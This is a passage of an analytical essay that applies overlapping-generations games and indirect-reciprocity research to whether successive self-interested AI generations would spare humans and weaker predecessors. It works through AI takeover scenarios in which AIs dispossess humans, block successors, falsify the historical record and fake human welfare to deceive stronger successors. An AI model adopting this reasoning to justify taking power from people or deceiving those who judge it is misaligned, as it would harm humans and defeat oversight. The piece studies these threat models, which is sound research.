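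Letting each other inspect their minds is as risky for AIs as it would be for alien strangers, because it exposes their weaknesses and a stronger AI might fake what it shows. Agents of unequal or unknown strength may therefore still want to see each other's track records.

In a chain, most of this risk falls on the older generation. The second AI generation might be able to read the first one's mind without its consent, while the first might understand the second no better than humans understood the first. FairBot's method would then fail, because it requires each side to verify the other. AIs of equal ability could make reliable agreements among themselves, but none could be sure that its successor would keep a promise. Each generation would eventually be in the position humans are in now.

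### The three points of dispute

Whether self-interest could protect humans from AIs that don't care about them depends on three questions.

**Can a chain ordered by strength sustain the sparing norm?** The last-round argument applies most clearly to an AI that has no stronger successor to fear. A generation that expects a stronger successor still has another round to play. But if it also expects some later generation to have no successor, it must consider whether that final generation would reward restraint, and whether the generations before it would have any reason to do so.

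A record of sparing weaker predecessors helps an AI generation only if its successor learns of the record and believes it. A generation that destroyed humans would also have destroyed the witnesses most likely to contradict its account.

A norm of protecting predecessors might not cover those who can never be strong. AIs could adopt a rule that protects every earlier generation, including humans, or one that protects only earlier generations of AI. Both rules would protect an AI equally well from its successor, but the second would let the first AI generation take everything that humans have.

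## Can a chain ordered by strength sustain a norm of sparing?

A pay-as-you-go pension scheme poses a similar problem. Workers support retired people who can no longer do anything for them, and they count on younger workers to support them later. A selfish worker would rather keep the money and still draw a pension, so the scheme lasts only if workers who refuse to pay lose their own pensions.

Economists study such arrangements as overlapping-generations games, which continue forever with players who live for a limited time and meet the generations just before and after their own. Paul Samuelson introduced the overlapping-generations model in 1958, and in 1975 Peter Hammond used it to show that selfish players could sustain a pension scheme.

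### From pensions to organisations

Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) gave Hammond's game monetary payoffs in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*. Players act in turn. The first makes no choice, and each later player chooses once whether to support the player just before. A player who gives support earns 50 guilders if the next player also gives support and 15 if not. A player who refuses earns 70 if the next player gives support and 30 if not. A player therefore earns more by refusing whenever the next player's choice doesn't depend on their own.

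Now suppose every player supports their predecessor if everyone before them gave support, and otherwise refuses. A supporter earns 50 and a refuser 30, so each player has a selfish reason to give support. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger, because a single refusal ends support for good. The first player is in the position of humans in a chain of AI generations, since that player depends on the second player's choice but never makes one.

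Organisations are a more complicated case because their members work together for years. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with finite lives cooperate more in an organisation that has no end than a static model would predict. He also found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Dickson and Shepsle's *Working and Shirking* restates his result in a simple model where members contribute when young and stop at an agreed age.

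Suppose an organisation always has one young, one middle-aged and one old member. Each contribution takes 1.5 from the contributor and gives every member 1. If the young and middle-aged members contribute, everyone receives 2 in each period, and a member's net lifetime total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3. A middle-aged member who shirks receives 1 now and nothing in old age, because the others stop contributing. A middle-aged member who contributes nets 0.5 now and 2 in old age, and so is better off contributing.

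Old members never contribute, since nobody can punish them afterwards. In a game where everyone reaches the last round together, this would destroy cooperation in every earlier round too. Cooperation survives here because the other members still have years ahead of them when the old stop contributing.

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a much more general result, a folk theorem. Players with finite lives can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. Long lives and overlaps matter because a defector gains once, while the other players can withhold cooperation for many rounds.

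Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, note that Kandori assumed players who value future payoffs as much as present ones, although he remarked that slight impatience would make no difference. In 2021 Morooka proved a folk theorem that holds for any given degree of patience if the overlap is long enough, so impatient players can cooperate too.

Successive AI generations may not overlap for long as near-equals. A weaker generation can't punish a stronger one, so punishment would come from a single successor in a single decision. Hammond's game fits this case better than an organisation does, because each player in the game also chooses once and is judged once.

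### When sparing pays

None of these models has players who grow stronger from one generation to the next. Applying the pension game's reasoning to such a chain requires adding a discount for delay to the earlier condition, s × d × b > c. The resulting condition is a new derivation, not a published theorem.

Let p, which takes the place of s × d, be the chance that a stronger successor arrives, has the present generation at its mercy and follows the sparing norm. A successor that follows the norm spares a generation in good standing and takes from one in bad standing. Any other successor treats both alike, so p is the chance that a good record makes a difference. Because the reward comes later, the generation also values it less. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what one unit at the time of the successor's arrival is worth to it today. Sparing pays if

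δ × p × b > c.

With c = 1, b = 10 and δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 9p, so p must exceed 1/9, or about 0.11. Since p is the product of three chances, it would fall just short even if a successor had a 48% chance of arriving, a 48% chance of then having the generation at its mercy and a 48% chance of following the norm.

The discount factor depends on how long a generation expects to remain the strongest. Suppose it discounts the future by 5% a year. If its successor arrives after ten years, δ is about 0.6 and p must exceed 0.17. If the successor takes fifty years, δ is about 0.08. The reward of 10 is worth less than 0.8 today, so giving up 1 isn't justified even if the successor is certain to follow the norm. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the reason to spare, because it shortens each generation's time as the strongest. The delay wouldn't affect a generation that doesn't discount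 the future.

### The last generation

Suppose everyone knows that the fifth AI generation will be the last, because nothing stronger is possible. It has no successor to fear, so p is zero and it takes everything from the fourth, whatever the fourth has done. The fourth foresees this. Its successor will certainly arrive and have power over it, but won't reward a good record, so p is zero for the fourth as well, and it takes from the third. The same reasoning applies to the third, the second and finally the first, which takes from humans.

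Working back from the final decision in this way is called backward induction. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general theorem for games with a fixed number of rounds. If a single round has only one equilibrium in which every threat is credible, players choose that equilibrium in every round, no matter what happened earlier.

The chain doesn't have to end for this to happen. Suppose the fourth AI generation thinks it has only a 5% chance of meeting a stronger successor that follows the norm. It would give up 1 by sparing the third and expect only 0.45 in return, so it takes instead. If the earlier generations foresee this, they lose their reason to spare too, even if each is certain to have a stronger successor. Generations after the fourth can still follow the norm, because they may have successors who will judge them.

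But in the example, the third generation has reason to spare even if it sees only a 20% chance that the fourth will follow the norm, since 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 it gives up by sparing. It does better by taking only if it is at least 89% sure that the fourth will ignore its record, or about 99.9% sure if sparing means giving up 0.01 instead of 1. If the third generation has reason to spare, the second can count on it to follow the norm, which restores the incentive to spare for each earlier generation.

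Such doubt could arise because the fourth generation might have a successor after all, or because it might follow the norm for its own sake. In the second case, it must also be willing to take from a predecessor that had wronged others, because a generation that spared everyone out of kindness would give its predecessor no reason to behave well.

The norm can survive even if everyone knows that some generation will be the last, as long as nobody knows far in advance which one. Suppose each generation has an 80% chance of a stronger successor, and learns whether it will have one before deciding what to do about its predecessor. The last generation takes. Before an earlier generation learns whether it will have a successor, its chance of meeting one that follows the norm is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Once it knows a successor is coming, but not whether that successor will have one of its own, the chance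 is 0.8. Both are far above 0.11. But the last generation has no reason to spare humans either, so reputation would only have postponed their loss.

### Blocking, loyalty and limits

Three developments could lower p for AI in particular, and two of them are things a generation could bring about itself.

A generation could stop anyone from building a stronger successor. Suppose a successor is otherwise certain to arrive and has a 60% chance of following the norm. A generation that spares its predecessor and lets the successor come can expect −1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.4. If it blocks the successor, it can dispossess its predecessor and keep its own 10, worth 9 today. Blocking is then worthwhile if it uses up less than 4.6. Even if the successor were certain to follow the norm, blocking would be worthwhile if it used up less than 1, because the generation would no longer need to spare anyone.

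To prevent a successor, a generation would have to control everyone able to build one. A generation divided into rival groups might fail, since each group could gain an advantage by building a stronger system before the others did. This rivalry keeps a successor possible, so the generation still has a reason to spare its predecessors.

A generation could instead design its successor to be loyal. A loyal successor protects its maker whatever its maker has done, so the maker keeps 10 whether or not it spared its own predecessor, and sparing only makes it lose 1. Humans are trying to build AI systems that will protect them in this way. If the first AI generation were much better at this than humans, it would no longer face the threat meant to make it protect them. Doubt about the successor's loyalty also favors sparing. If the generation thinks there is a one in five chance that its successor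 will be disloyal but follow the norm, p is 0.2 and sparing is still worth the loss of 1.

A generation might also care about its successors as people care about their children. *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies families whose members live for one period and value the payoffs of all their descendants. If everyone can see the whole past, such a family behaves exactly like a single player who lives forever, and strong concern for descendants has the same effect as great patience. Rival AI families could then cooperate because each wants to protect its reputation for the sake of later members.

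The equivalence holds only if no family can die out. A family strong enough to eliminate another would not have to face the other's descendants, so the result offers little to a weak family that could be eliminated. A generation that saw its successor as its own continuation might also not mind handing everything over to it, and then it would not need the successor's mercy.

The remaining possibility is that capability reaches a ceiling, either because of physical limits or because further improvement is too difficult. The generation at the ceiling would then have no successor able to dispossess it. Only rivals of equal strength and the fear of being next, which Hanson describes, could restrain it.

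### One violation among four generations

Mistakes will happen in any long chain, and their effect depends on the assessment rule. Suppose a chain consists of humans and three AI generations, with c = 1 and b = 10. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no discounting and that a fifth generation will judge the last of the four by the same rule. If nobody breaks the norm, humans keep 10 and each AI generation ends with −1 + 10 = 9.

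Suppose the first AI generation dispossesses humans. Under image scoring, taking always damages the taker's reputation. If the second generation punishes the first by taking from it, the third sees another bad record and takes from the second, and so on down the chain. The second generation can avoid this by sparing the first, which preserves its good reputation and leaves it with 9 instead of nothing. But the first generation then keeps 10, more than if it had spared humans.

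Offerman and colleagues identify the same flaw in tit-for-tat, the rule of treating your predecessor as your predecessor treated the one before. If everyone follows it from the start, nobody gains by refusing support. But after one refusal, the next player does better by supporting the refuser than by punishing them, so the threat of punishment isn't credible.

Under standing rules, the second generation can take from the first without losing its reputation, because the first was in bad standing. The third then spares the second, and the norm is back in force after a single punishment. The totals are:

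| Generation | No violation | Image scoring, violation punished | Image scoring, violation ignored | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First AI | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second AI | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Third AI | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The second AI generation does best when its predecessor has broken the norm, because it keeps the payoff of 1 that it would have given up by sparing the first generation, and its own successor still spares it. In many repeated games, punishment also hurts the punisher, so theorists have to explain why anyone would carry it out. Here the punisher gains from punishing, so the threat against the first generation is credible.

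Each generation gains if it can persuade its successor that its predecessor deserved punishment, which gives it a motive to judge harshly or invent an offence. How well this would work depends on what later generations can find out about the past.

Humans end with nothing in all three columns that contain a violation. Standing rules repair the norm among the AIs but return nothing to the victim. In the donation game, an agent can make amends by helping the next deserving agent it meets. An AI generation has only one immediate predecessor, and if it destroys that predecessor, it has nobody left to repay. If humans had survived, the second AI generation could give them what it took from the first. But a duty to do so would cancel its profit from punishing. The current sparing norm requires only that it leave humans what they still hold.

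So standing rules protect humans only if they deter the first violation. In the table, the first AI generation loses 9 by dispossessing humans. A self-interested generation that expected this judgment would refrain, but one that made an error or saw little chance of a successor might not. The first generation would also have no earlier AI's punishment to learn from, and humans would bear the harm of its mistake.

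### Why taking can become the rule

The norm may never take hold, even when a stronger successor is likely and there is no known last generation. "Always take" is an equilibrium of the chain as well as sparing, just as a population in which nobody helps is stable in the donation game. If every generation expects its successor to take regardless of its record, a generation that spares its predecessor gives up a payoff of 1 and gets nothing in return.

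The two can have the same c, b and δ, and the same chance that a stronger successor will arrive. They differ in the expectation that the successor will follow the norm, which is part of p. Hammond thought it reasonable to assume that players would see that the cooperative outcome was in their own interest and settle on it, but one generation can't secure that outcome alone.

Many equilibria lie between these extremes. In their model of organisations, Dickson and Shepsle found that if members can sustain some number of working years, they can also sustain any smaller number, including none. A chain could likewise settle on a weaker norm. If a generation had to leave its predecessor only half as much, it would give up 0.5 by sparing and gain 5 later, and p would still have to exceed 0.11. We therefore can't use the condition to predict how much of their property humans would keep.

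Dickson and Shepsle show that the rule people prefer changes as they age, because they disregard work they have already done. Someone in the eighth of eleven periods may prefer a rule under which members stop working after seven, even though the same person would have chosen a longer working life at the start. The generation in power has a similar temptation in a chain. It would do best by taking from its predecessor and then persuading its successor that the norm starts now, with earlier offences forgiven. That would leave it with 10 instead of 9. If every successor accepted this argument, no generation would ever have to spare its predecessor.

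Humans may be able to influence which expectation forms, because they come first and will build at least the first AI generation. A widely known rule might help selfish agents coordinate on sparing, just as a rule about which side of the road to use helps drivers. But while a driver who breaks the rule is in danger immediately, an AI generation that doesn't spare its predecessor is in danger only when its own successor arrives.

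### How people play these games

To test whether people find the cooperative equilibrium, Offerman and colleagues had 77 participants at Tilburg University play the pension game. Each had at most one turn and could see all the earlier choices. After every turn, the line had a 90% chance of continuing, so nobody knew who would be last. Participants also wrote down a strategy covering every position and every possible history. Of the 77, 39 received only the rules. The other 38 also read an earlier participant's recommendation to follow the grim trigger, with an explanation of why it was in everyone's interest.

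Without the recommendation, players supported their predecessor in 5 of 31 choices (16%). With it, they did so in 11 of 30 (37%). The difference was only marginally significant, with four lines of players in each group. The written strategies explain the low figures. In the first group, 72% of participants planned to refuse whatever happened, and only two of the 39 wrote something like a trigger strategy. After the recommendation, just over half wrote a strategy of that type, but 42% still planned always to refuse. The published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), reports as its main finding that participants fail to exploit the way the game links one player's choice to the next.

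Fourteen participants in the two groups invented their own trigger strategies, and ten of these strategies called for refusal in second place, where the player had no earlier choices to go by. The first AI generation would be in that place, after humans. Cautious agents may be willing to continue a norm they can see at work but not to start one.

Two participants, one in each group, independently invented a version of standing. They would refuse to support a defector but not someone who had punished a defector. Offerman and colleagues call this strategy "defector-detector". A player using it counts the consecutive refusals just before their turn. One refusal means the predecessor did wrong and deserves refusal, while two mean the predecessor was punishing someone else and deserves support. An ideal defector-detector therefore refuses after an odd number of consecutive refusals and gives support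 otherwise.

Offerman and colleagues simulated a million random orderings of the strategies to see how they would work together. Support stayed near 18% among strategies from the group without advice. Among those from the group with advice, it began at 37% but soon fell to 7%, because each player who always refused caused all later players using the grim strategy to refuse too. Replacing the recommended grim strategy with tit-for-tat raised the eventual rate only to 9%. Replacing it with defector-detector raised the average to 23%, which supports the theoretical case for standing. But with so many players always refusing, those who used defector-detector earned slightly less on average than the refusers and ran a greater risk.

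Five people who had adopted the grim strategy gave support in the actual game when their strategy called for refusal. Humans might hope for such leniency from AI, but it also weakens the punishment that the norm depends on.

These results suggest that selfish agents may not find the norm by themselves, but the stakes in the experiment were less favourable than they might be in a chain. If every other player always refuses, a player gains from giving support only when the chance that the next player will reward it exceeds 3/7, or 43%. That threshold is 11% in the chain example, and it would be far lower for an AI that could spare humans while giving up almost nothing. The same share of committed refusers would do less damage there if the others used standing rather than a grim trigger.

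Offerman and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Heijden and others in which cooperation didn't increase when people played an overlapping-generations game repeatedly. They also doubt that people get such practice in real life, because someone who finds out in old age whether their children will support them can't go back and treat their own parents differently. An AI generation that had already dispossessed its predecessor could likewise find out too late how its successor will treat it.

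Overlap may help less than the theorems imply. In *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, Xu and Potters (2018) compared two-member organisations that replaced one member at a time to those that replaced both together. Only the first arrangement lets a newcomer reward or punish the remaining member for how they treated an earlier one. Xu and Potters found "at best weak support" for the idea that overlap promotes cooperation. Newcomers did respond to the organisation's history, as the cooperative equilibrium requires, but not enough to raise cooperation substantially.

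People have sometimes done better outside the laboratory. *On the Mechanics of Human Cooperation* (Kandori and Obayashi, 2014) studies a community union, a type of labour union that workers can join individually. Its structure closely resembles an overlapping-generations game. The founders needed cooperation but did not know how they would sustain it when they set the union up. The union resolved about 3,000 labour disputes and gave rise to several other unions, even though members could observe very little of each other's conduct. The paper identifies a simple code of conduct that could account for this success. However, the union's members needed one another's help, and none was strong enough to take everything the others had.

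## Would later generations know who had spared whom?

Players in the pension experiment could see every earlier choice. A later AI generation might know much less about the past, and the generation it has to judge may have written most of the surviving history.

Random gaps in the record do limited damage to cooperation. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two kinds of gap in the donation game with public assessment. In the first, observers miss some of a donor's acts and keep their old opinion until they see another. Cooperation is then exactly as stable as if they saw everything. Observers are less likely to notice a refusal, but a bad reputation lasts longer, and the two effects cancel out. In the second, donors sometimes can't find out a recipient's reputation, and they help anyone they know nothing about. The payoffs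 then imply the same condition for cooperation as under image scoring, q × b > c, where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation.

A chain is closer to the second case. Each generation decides only once what to do about its predecessor, so a successor that missed the decision will not see another. The expected reward therefore depends on q, the chance that the successor learns the record, and sparing the predecessor is worthwhile if δ × p × q × b > c. With c = 1, b = 10, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, a successor must have at least a 22% chance of finding out.

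### A memory with a fixed limit

The damage is much greater if everyone knows that records go back only so far. Bhaskar (1998) showed in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* that even mild limits on people's knowledge of the past prevent selfish players from sustaining transfers from the young to the old with pure strategies, which are plans that involve no randomness. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) gave the most general version of the argument in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*.

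The same reasoning applies to a chain of AI generations. If each generation knows only the two most recent decisions about whether to spare a predecessor or take from it, the second and third generations would know how the first treated humans, but the fourth would not.

1. The fourth generation can't base its treatment of the third on what happened to humans. The third therefore has the same prospects whether or not the first spared them.
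2. The third generation always has one best choice. Depending on what the fourth does, it ends with 9 or −1 if it spares the second and with 10 or 0 if it takes, and no two of these are equal. It makes the same choice whatever happened to humans.
3. The second generation foresees that the third will ignore what happened to humans. Its own prospects don't depend on it either, so it treats the first in the same way whether the first spared humans or not.
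4. The first generation gains nothing by sparing humans, so it takes everything.

A longer memory would only add steps to the argument. If records went back a hundred decisions, the hundred-and-first generation would be the last to know about humans. It would have no reason to act on that knowledge, and the same reasoning would then apply to each earlier generation, back to the second. This holds even if the chain of generations never ends. Yoon (2001) likewise found in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if newcomers can observe only recent history.

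Random choices seem to solve this problem. Suppose every generation spares a predecessor that spared, and spares one that took with a probability of 90%. A generation that spares loses 1 and gains 10, for a total of 9, and one that takes can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9. Since both choices leave it equally well off, it has no reason to depart from the rule. If everyone follows the rule, everyone spares, and each generation needs to know only one earlier decision. Bhaskar found that mixed strategies, which include such random choices, can sustain transfers even when players have very little information.

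But this works only if each generation is exactly indifferent. Suppose a generation gives up slightly more or less than 1 by sparing, and only that generation knows the amount. It then does better by sparing if it gives up 0.99 and by taking if it gives up 1.01, whatever its predecessor's record. A good record therefore no longer brings better treatment, so even a generation that would give up only 0.99 does better by taking. Bhaskar found that once players' preferences vary slightly at random, the only outcome left is one with no transfers. If gifts can be any size, a pure-strategy equilibrium with efficient transfers exists, as Bhaskar and colleagues note, but small variations in preferences destroy it too.

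The obvious reply is to keep complete records. The reasoning starts from the last generation to know what happened to humans, and with complete records there would be no such generation. It would also have no starting point if records could disappear at any time but had no fixed expiry date.

The proof also requires that only one player moves at a time. When several players move at once, each can have a firm reason to base its move on past events because it expects the others to do so. Rival groups within an AI generation might therefore sustain the norm with a short memory if they had to decide at the same time what to do about their predecessor.

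Finally, the proof covers only past events that make no difference to anyone's present payoffs. If a predecessor's violent record shows that it is dangerous, a successor has reason to act on that record even if nobody will ever judge the successor. How much this protects humans depends on what sparing a predecessor reveals about the generation that spared it.

Vaguer records can work better than exact ones. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, each player can give up 1 to give the previous player 2, and sees only how many of the last two players helped. Each player helps if both did and otherwise refuses. A player who sees that only one helped can't tell which one refused. If it assumes the latest player did, it should refuse too, because its own successor will see at most one helper whatever it does. The threat to refuse is therefore credible and everyone helps, although a single refusal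 would end all help for good.

Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, found a similar effect in large societies that punish untrustworthy people with temporary exclusion. If everyone can see exactly when an exclusion will end, people profit from trusting offenders who are about to return, and the system breaks down. A record that doesn't distinguish recent offenders from those about to return can prevent this.

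### Accounts passed down from predecessors

Generations could also tell each other about the past. *Organizations and overlapping generations games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2004) models organisations in which each member replaces someone with the same preferences and knows about earlier events only from what that person tells them. If passing on the information takes any effort, selfish members won't do it. Almost any cooperative outcome then becomes possible only if members care about their successors, and the paper shows that this concern is enough when the messages are public and either the effort is small enough or the concern is strong enough. Some punishments come long after both the victim and the offender have gone.

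An AI generation that sees its successor as a threat has no such concern for it. It also has a reason to lie, since its account will help decide its own fate. Bhaskar and colleagues expect a similar problem when a retiring owner sells a firm. If the price depends on the firm's history, the owner will report whichever history brings the highest price, so buyers have no reason to believe the report.

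Physical evidence doesn't always correct a false account. *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2009) models two countries that can choose all-out war. In its example, all-out war gives each country a payoff of −10, although either could guarantee itself at least −8 by acting differently. Each generation of leaders receives a private account from its own predecessors and sees imperfect public evidence of what happened. If leaders care enough about the future, the countries can end up fighting almost all the time, however accurate the evidence is, because everyone relies on the inherited accounts and ignores the evidence.

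This is only one possible equilibrium, and it requires leaders who care about their own country's later generations. In a variation where leaders saw only the public evidence about their rival's actions, private accounts became useless and constant war could not occur. A shared log would likewise be most useful to AIs if no generation had a private version of events that it trusted more.

### When observers disagree

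Observers who read the same log may still reach different verdicts. Under private assessment, each observer forms its own opinion of everyone else. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, attribute disagreement to observers missing an act, making mistakes or applying different rules.

One mistaken judgment can lead to many more. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all start with good reputations and follow Stern Judging, which condemns anyone who helps a bad agent. Ada helps someone, but Cleo thinks she refused and judges her bad. Ben, who saw correctly, helps Ada, so Cleo judges him bad too. Cleo then refuses to help Ada, so Ben judges Cleo bad. The group is now split into two camps that condemn each other, although everyone follows the same rule. Under Simple Standing, Cleo would not have condemned Ben for helping Ada, but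 Ben would still have condemned Cleo for refusing.

In 2018 Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated the leading eight norms with private, noisy and incomplete information, and found that the norms no longer reliably produced cooperation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) shows how errors build up. In its simulation of 90 agents, a third followed one of the leading eight norms, a third always helped and a third never did. Without errors, those who followed the norm judged everyone correctly. When they misread 5% of acts, they considered one another bad 11.6% of the time, because the first mistakes led to further disagreements. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) reports a simulation in which some norms sustained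 cooperation under public assessment but not under private assessment.

Forgiveness can make matters worse. When the norm-followers in the 2021 simulation overlooked 5% of the offences they would normally condemn, they considered one another bad 12.5% of the time, up from 11.6%, and considered defectors good 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%. An observer who forgives an offence at random disagrees with the observers who condemn it. Occasionally helping an agent with a bad reputation worked slightly better, and norm-followers then considered one another bad 10.9% of the time. But Schmid and colleagues did not find high cooperation in noisy conditions with either kind of generosity.

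Graded reputations work better. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) models observers who raise or lower an agent's score by one after each act, on a scale such as −5 to 5, and treat the agent as good if the score is at least zero. A single misread act then rarely changes their judgment. Four of the leading eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts. AI generations could grade each other this way over centuries of dealings with a predecessor that is still running. But destroying a predecessor is a single act, and the score would be a poor summary of it however well the agent behaved before or after.

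Standing rules require observers to know about an agent's partners, their partners' partners and so on. Another approach requires observers to know less. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) uses a record that counts only an agent's own refusals. Two agents help each other if both have refused fewer than a set number of times.

Whether this works depends on two quantities, each measured as a multiple of what an agent gains from mutual help. Let g be the extra gain from refusing a partner who helps, and l the loss from helping a partner who refuses. Simple records sustain cooperation if

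g < l / (1 + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the right-hand side is about 0.71, and up to 71% of the population can be cooperators when lives are long and errors are rare. But in the donation game, a helper gives up the same amount whatever its partner does, so g equals l and the condition fails. It would probably fail in a chain too, because a weaker predecessor usually can't affect what its successor gives up by sparing it. A predecessor that is still dangerous would be an exception.

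Standing rules need less information in a line of generations than in a large population. Under Simple Standing, a generation that spared its predecessor is in good standing whatever the predecessor had done. A successor has to look further back only if the generation it is judging took from its own predecessor, because it must then find out whether the taking was justified.

### When the survivor controls the evidence

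With no human witnesses left, a generation that had destroyed humans could claim that the humans had attacked first, died out in a war of their own or given up their property willingly.

A successor could deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. If humans were missing, it would treat the generation that had power over them as guilty unless strong evidence showed otherwise. This would sometimes punish an innocent generation, for example if humans had destroyed themselves. But it would give every generation a reason to prevent that and to keep good evidence.

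Surviving humans could tell each new generation who had spared them. But the result on limited memory holds even if one player lives forever and remembers everything, because in the model that player can't inform the others. Humans would have to reach the successor and convince it. Fear might also lead them to praise whoever had power over them, so their testimony would be most reliable once the successor could protect them.

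Durable logs could preserve the record without depending on anyone's courage. If rival groups each held a signed copy, nobody could alter the record without all of them noticing. A signature can prove that a file hasn't changed, but not that its contents were true. Bhaskar (1994), in *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded*, suggests that money might make up for limited memory. Someone who holds money has usually given something up for it, so the money works as a receipt. A predecessor could also issue receipts for good treatment, but a generation strong enough to take everything could force it to sign them.

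*Memory and Markets*, by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, finds that when the average quality of sellers is low, permanent records always cause the market to break down, while deleting records at the right time can keep trade going. The paper recommends keeping good records briefly and bad ones for long but limited periods. If most AI generations had done something wrong, a complete archive could likewise give a successor grounds to condemn all of them. But deleting old offences on a fixed schedule would bring back the problem of limited memory.

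### Faked welfare and cheap kindness

A generation might keep a few people drugged or frightened into looking content, or simulate a thriving human society that no longer exists. Suppose producing such a fake lowers a generation's payoff by 0.2, while sparing humans lowers it by 1. An honest generation ends with −1 + 10 = 9. A faker ends with 9.8 if its successor believes the evidence, but with −0.2 if not. Faking is therefore the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 8%. The deception may be unlikely to succeed, since the successor would be more capable than the faker and could inspect whatever was left of humanity.

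Widespread faking could still harm honest generations. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent other people's. Players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. If successors did the same, honest generations would gain nothing from a good record.

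If sparing humans takes almost no resources, a generation has little reason to fake it, but doing it is also weak evidence of good character. Suppose half of all AI generations are peaceful, and the other half would attack a successor if they could. All the peaceful ones spare humans, and so do 90% of the aggressive ones, because it is an easy way to look good. A successor that sees a good record should then raise its estimate that the predecessor is peaceful only from 50% to 53%. If sparing humans took so many resources that only 10% of the aggressive generations did it, while all the peaceful ones still did, the estimate would rise to 91%.

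A bad record remains very informative in both cases. In the example, only aggressive generations dispossess humans, so a successor that learns of a dispossession can be certain that its predecessor is aggressive. This may be enough to protect humans, because a generation's incentive to spare them depends on how much worse its successor would treat it for dispossessing them. But some successors might leave a predecessor in place only if they were, say, 80% sure it was peaceful. Sparing humans when that takes little sacrifice would not make such a successor sure enough, so it would take from its predecessor either way and the predecessor would gain nothing by sparing them.

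### A judge who keeps the proceeds

As the four-generation example showed, a successor gains by finding its predecessor guilty. Donors in the donation game also save c when they refuse a bad agent, but under public assessment no single donor decides who is bad. Some models add a punishment that also lowers the punisher's own payoff, and Kim and Murase found that adding it sustained cooperation under a wider range of conditions when reputations were sometimes unknown. The calculations below are not published results. They extend the standing rules to a judge who gains from a guilty verdict.

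Suppose the second AI generation takes from the first and claims that the first had wronged humans. If the third believes the claim, the second ends with 10. If not, the second loses its standing and ends with nothing. Sparing the first would have guaranteed the second 9 under Simple Standing, so it does better by taking only if the chance that the third will believe it is above 90%, whether the accusation is true or false. The norm works as intended if the evidence is good enough to give true accusations more than a 90% chance of being believed and false ones less than that.

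The less the second generation gives up by sparing the first, the surer it must be that the third will believe its accusation before it punishes the first. If it gives up only 0.01, it needs to be 99.9% sure. This protects an innocent first generation almost completely, but it also protects a guilty one, since the second would rather give up 0.01 than risk losing 10 over a true accusation. The first generation could then dispossess humans with little fear of punishment.

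Stern Judging restores the threat by also condemning anyone who spares a guilty predecessor. The second generation then does better by taking if the chance that the third will believe the accusation is above about 50%, or 45% if sparing uses up 1 unit. But a false accusation needs only the same chance of being believed, and a single disagreement spreads easily under Stern Judging. Strict norms can be fragile even without private opinions. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) found that cooperation can collapse under norms that punish good agents for helping bad ones, while norms that allow such help can preserve it.

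The third generation has a motive to be unfair too, because it gains by rejecting the second's defence. A biased judge can still deter wrongdoing if it condemns the guilty noticeably more often than the innocent, but a clean record is worth nothing if it condemns everyone. For example, a generation might give up 1 unit by sparing its predecessor and lose 10 if its own successor dispossesses it. If successors dispossess 80% of innocent predecessors and 95% of guilty ones, a clean record is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units, which is more than the generation gives up by sparing.

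The best remedy is to ensure that the judge gains nothing from a conviction. If whatever the second generation took from a guilty predecessor went to the surviving victims, the second generation would end with 9 whether it convicted or acquitted, and even a small penalty for false verdicts would make honesty the better choice. Judges could also come from groups with nothing to gain, and if everyone adopted their verdict, private disagreements would matter less. But whoever controlled such a court could use it as a weapon, as AI agents have done with enforcement systems in experiments. A court could restrain the strongest generation only while that generation consisted of several groups and none of them could ignore the others.

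## Would the norm cover those who can never be strong?

Even a perfectly fair court with complete records would enforce only the rules the AIs had adopted. If those rules protected earlier AI generations but not humans, the court would find that the first AI generation had broken no rule by taking everything humans owned.

Humans would be especially easy to exclude from the norm if they became permanently vulnerable, meaning that they could never again contribute to the AIs or harm them. Gauthier conceded that his theory excludes people born with disabilities. Critics consider such exclusion a fatal flaw in any theory of justice based on mutual advantage, an argument they call the Vulnerability Objection. Much of the recent debate is about two games in which agents earn help by helping others, as generations in a chain would.

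### Helping people who can never help back

Sugden based his mutual aid game on a custom in British working-class communities before the welfare state. When illness or injury kept someone from work, the others took up a voluntary collection. In the game, one randomly chosen worker falls sick each period, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. Only workers in good standing are entitled to help, and a worker who loses that standing by wrongly refusing to contribute can regain it by making the next required contribution.

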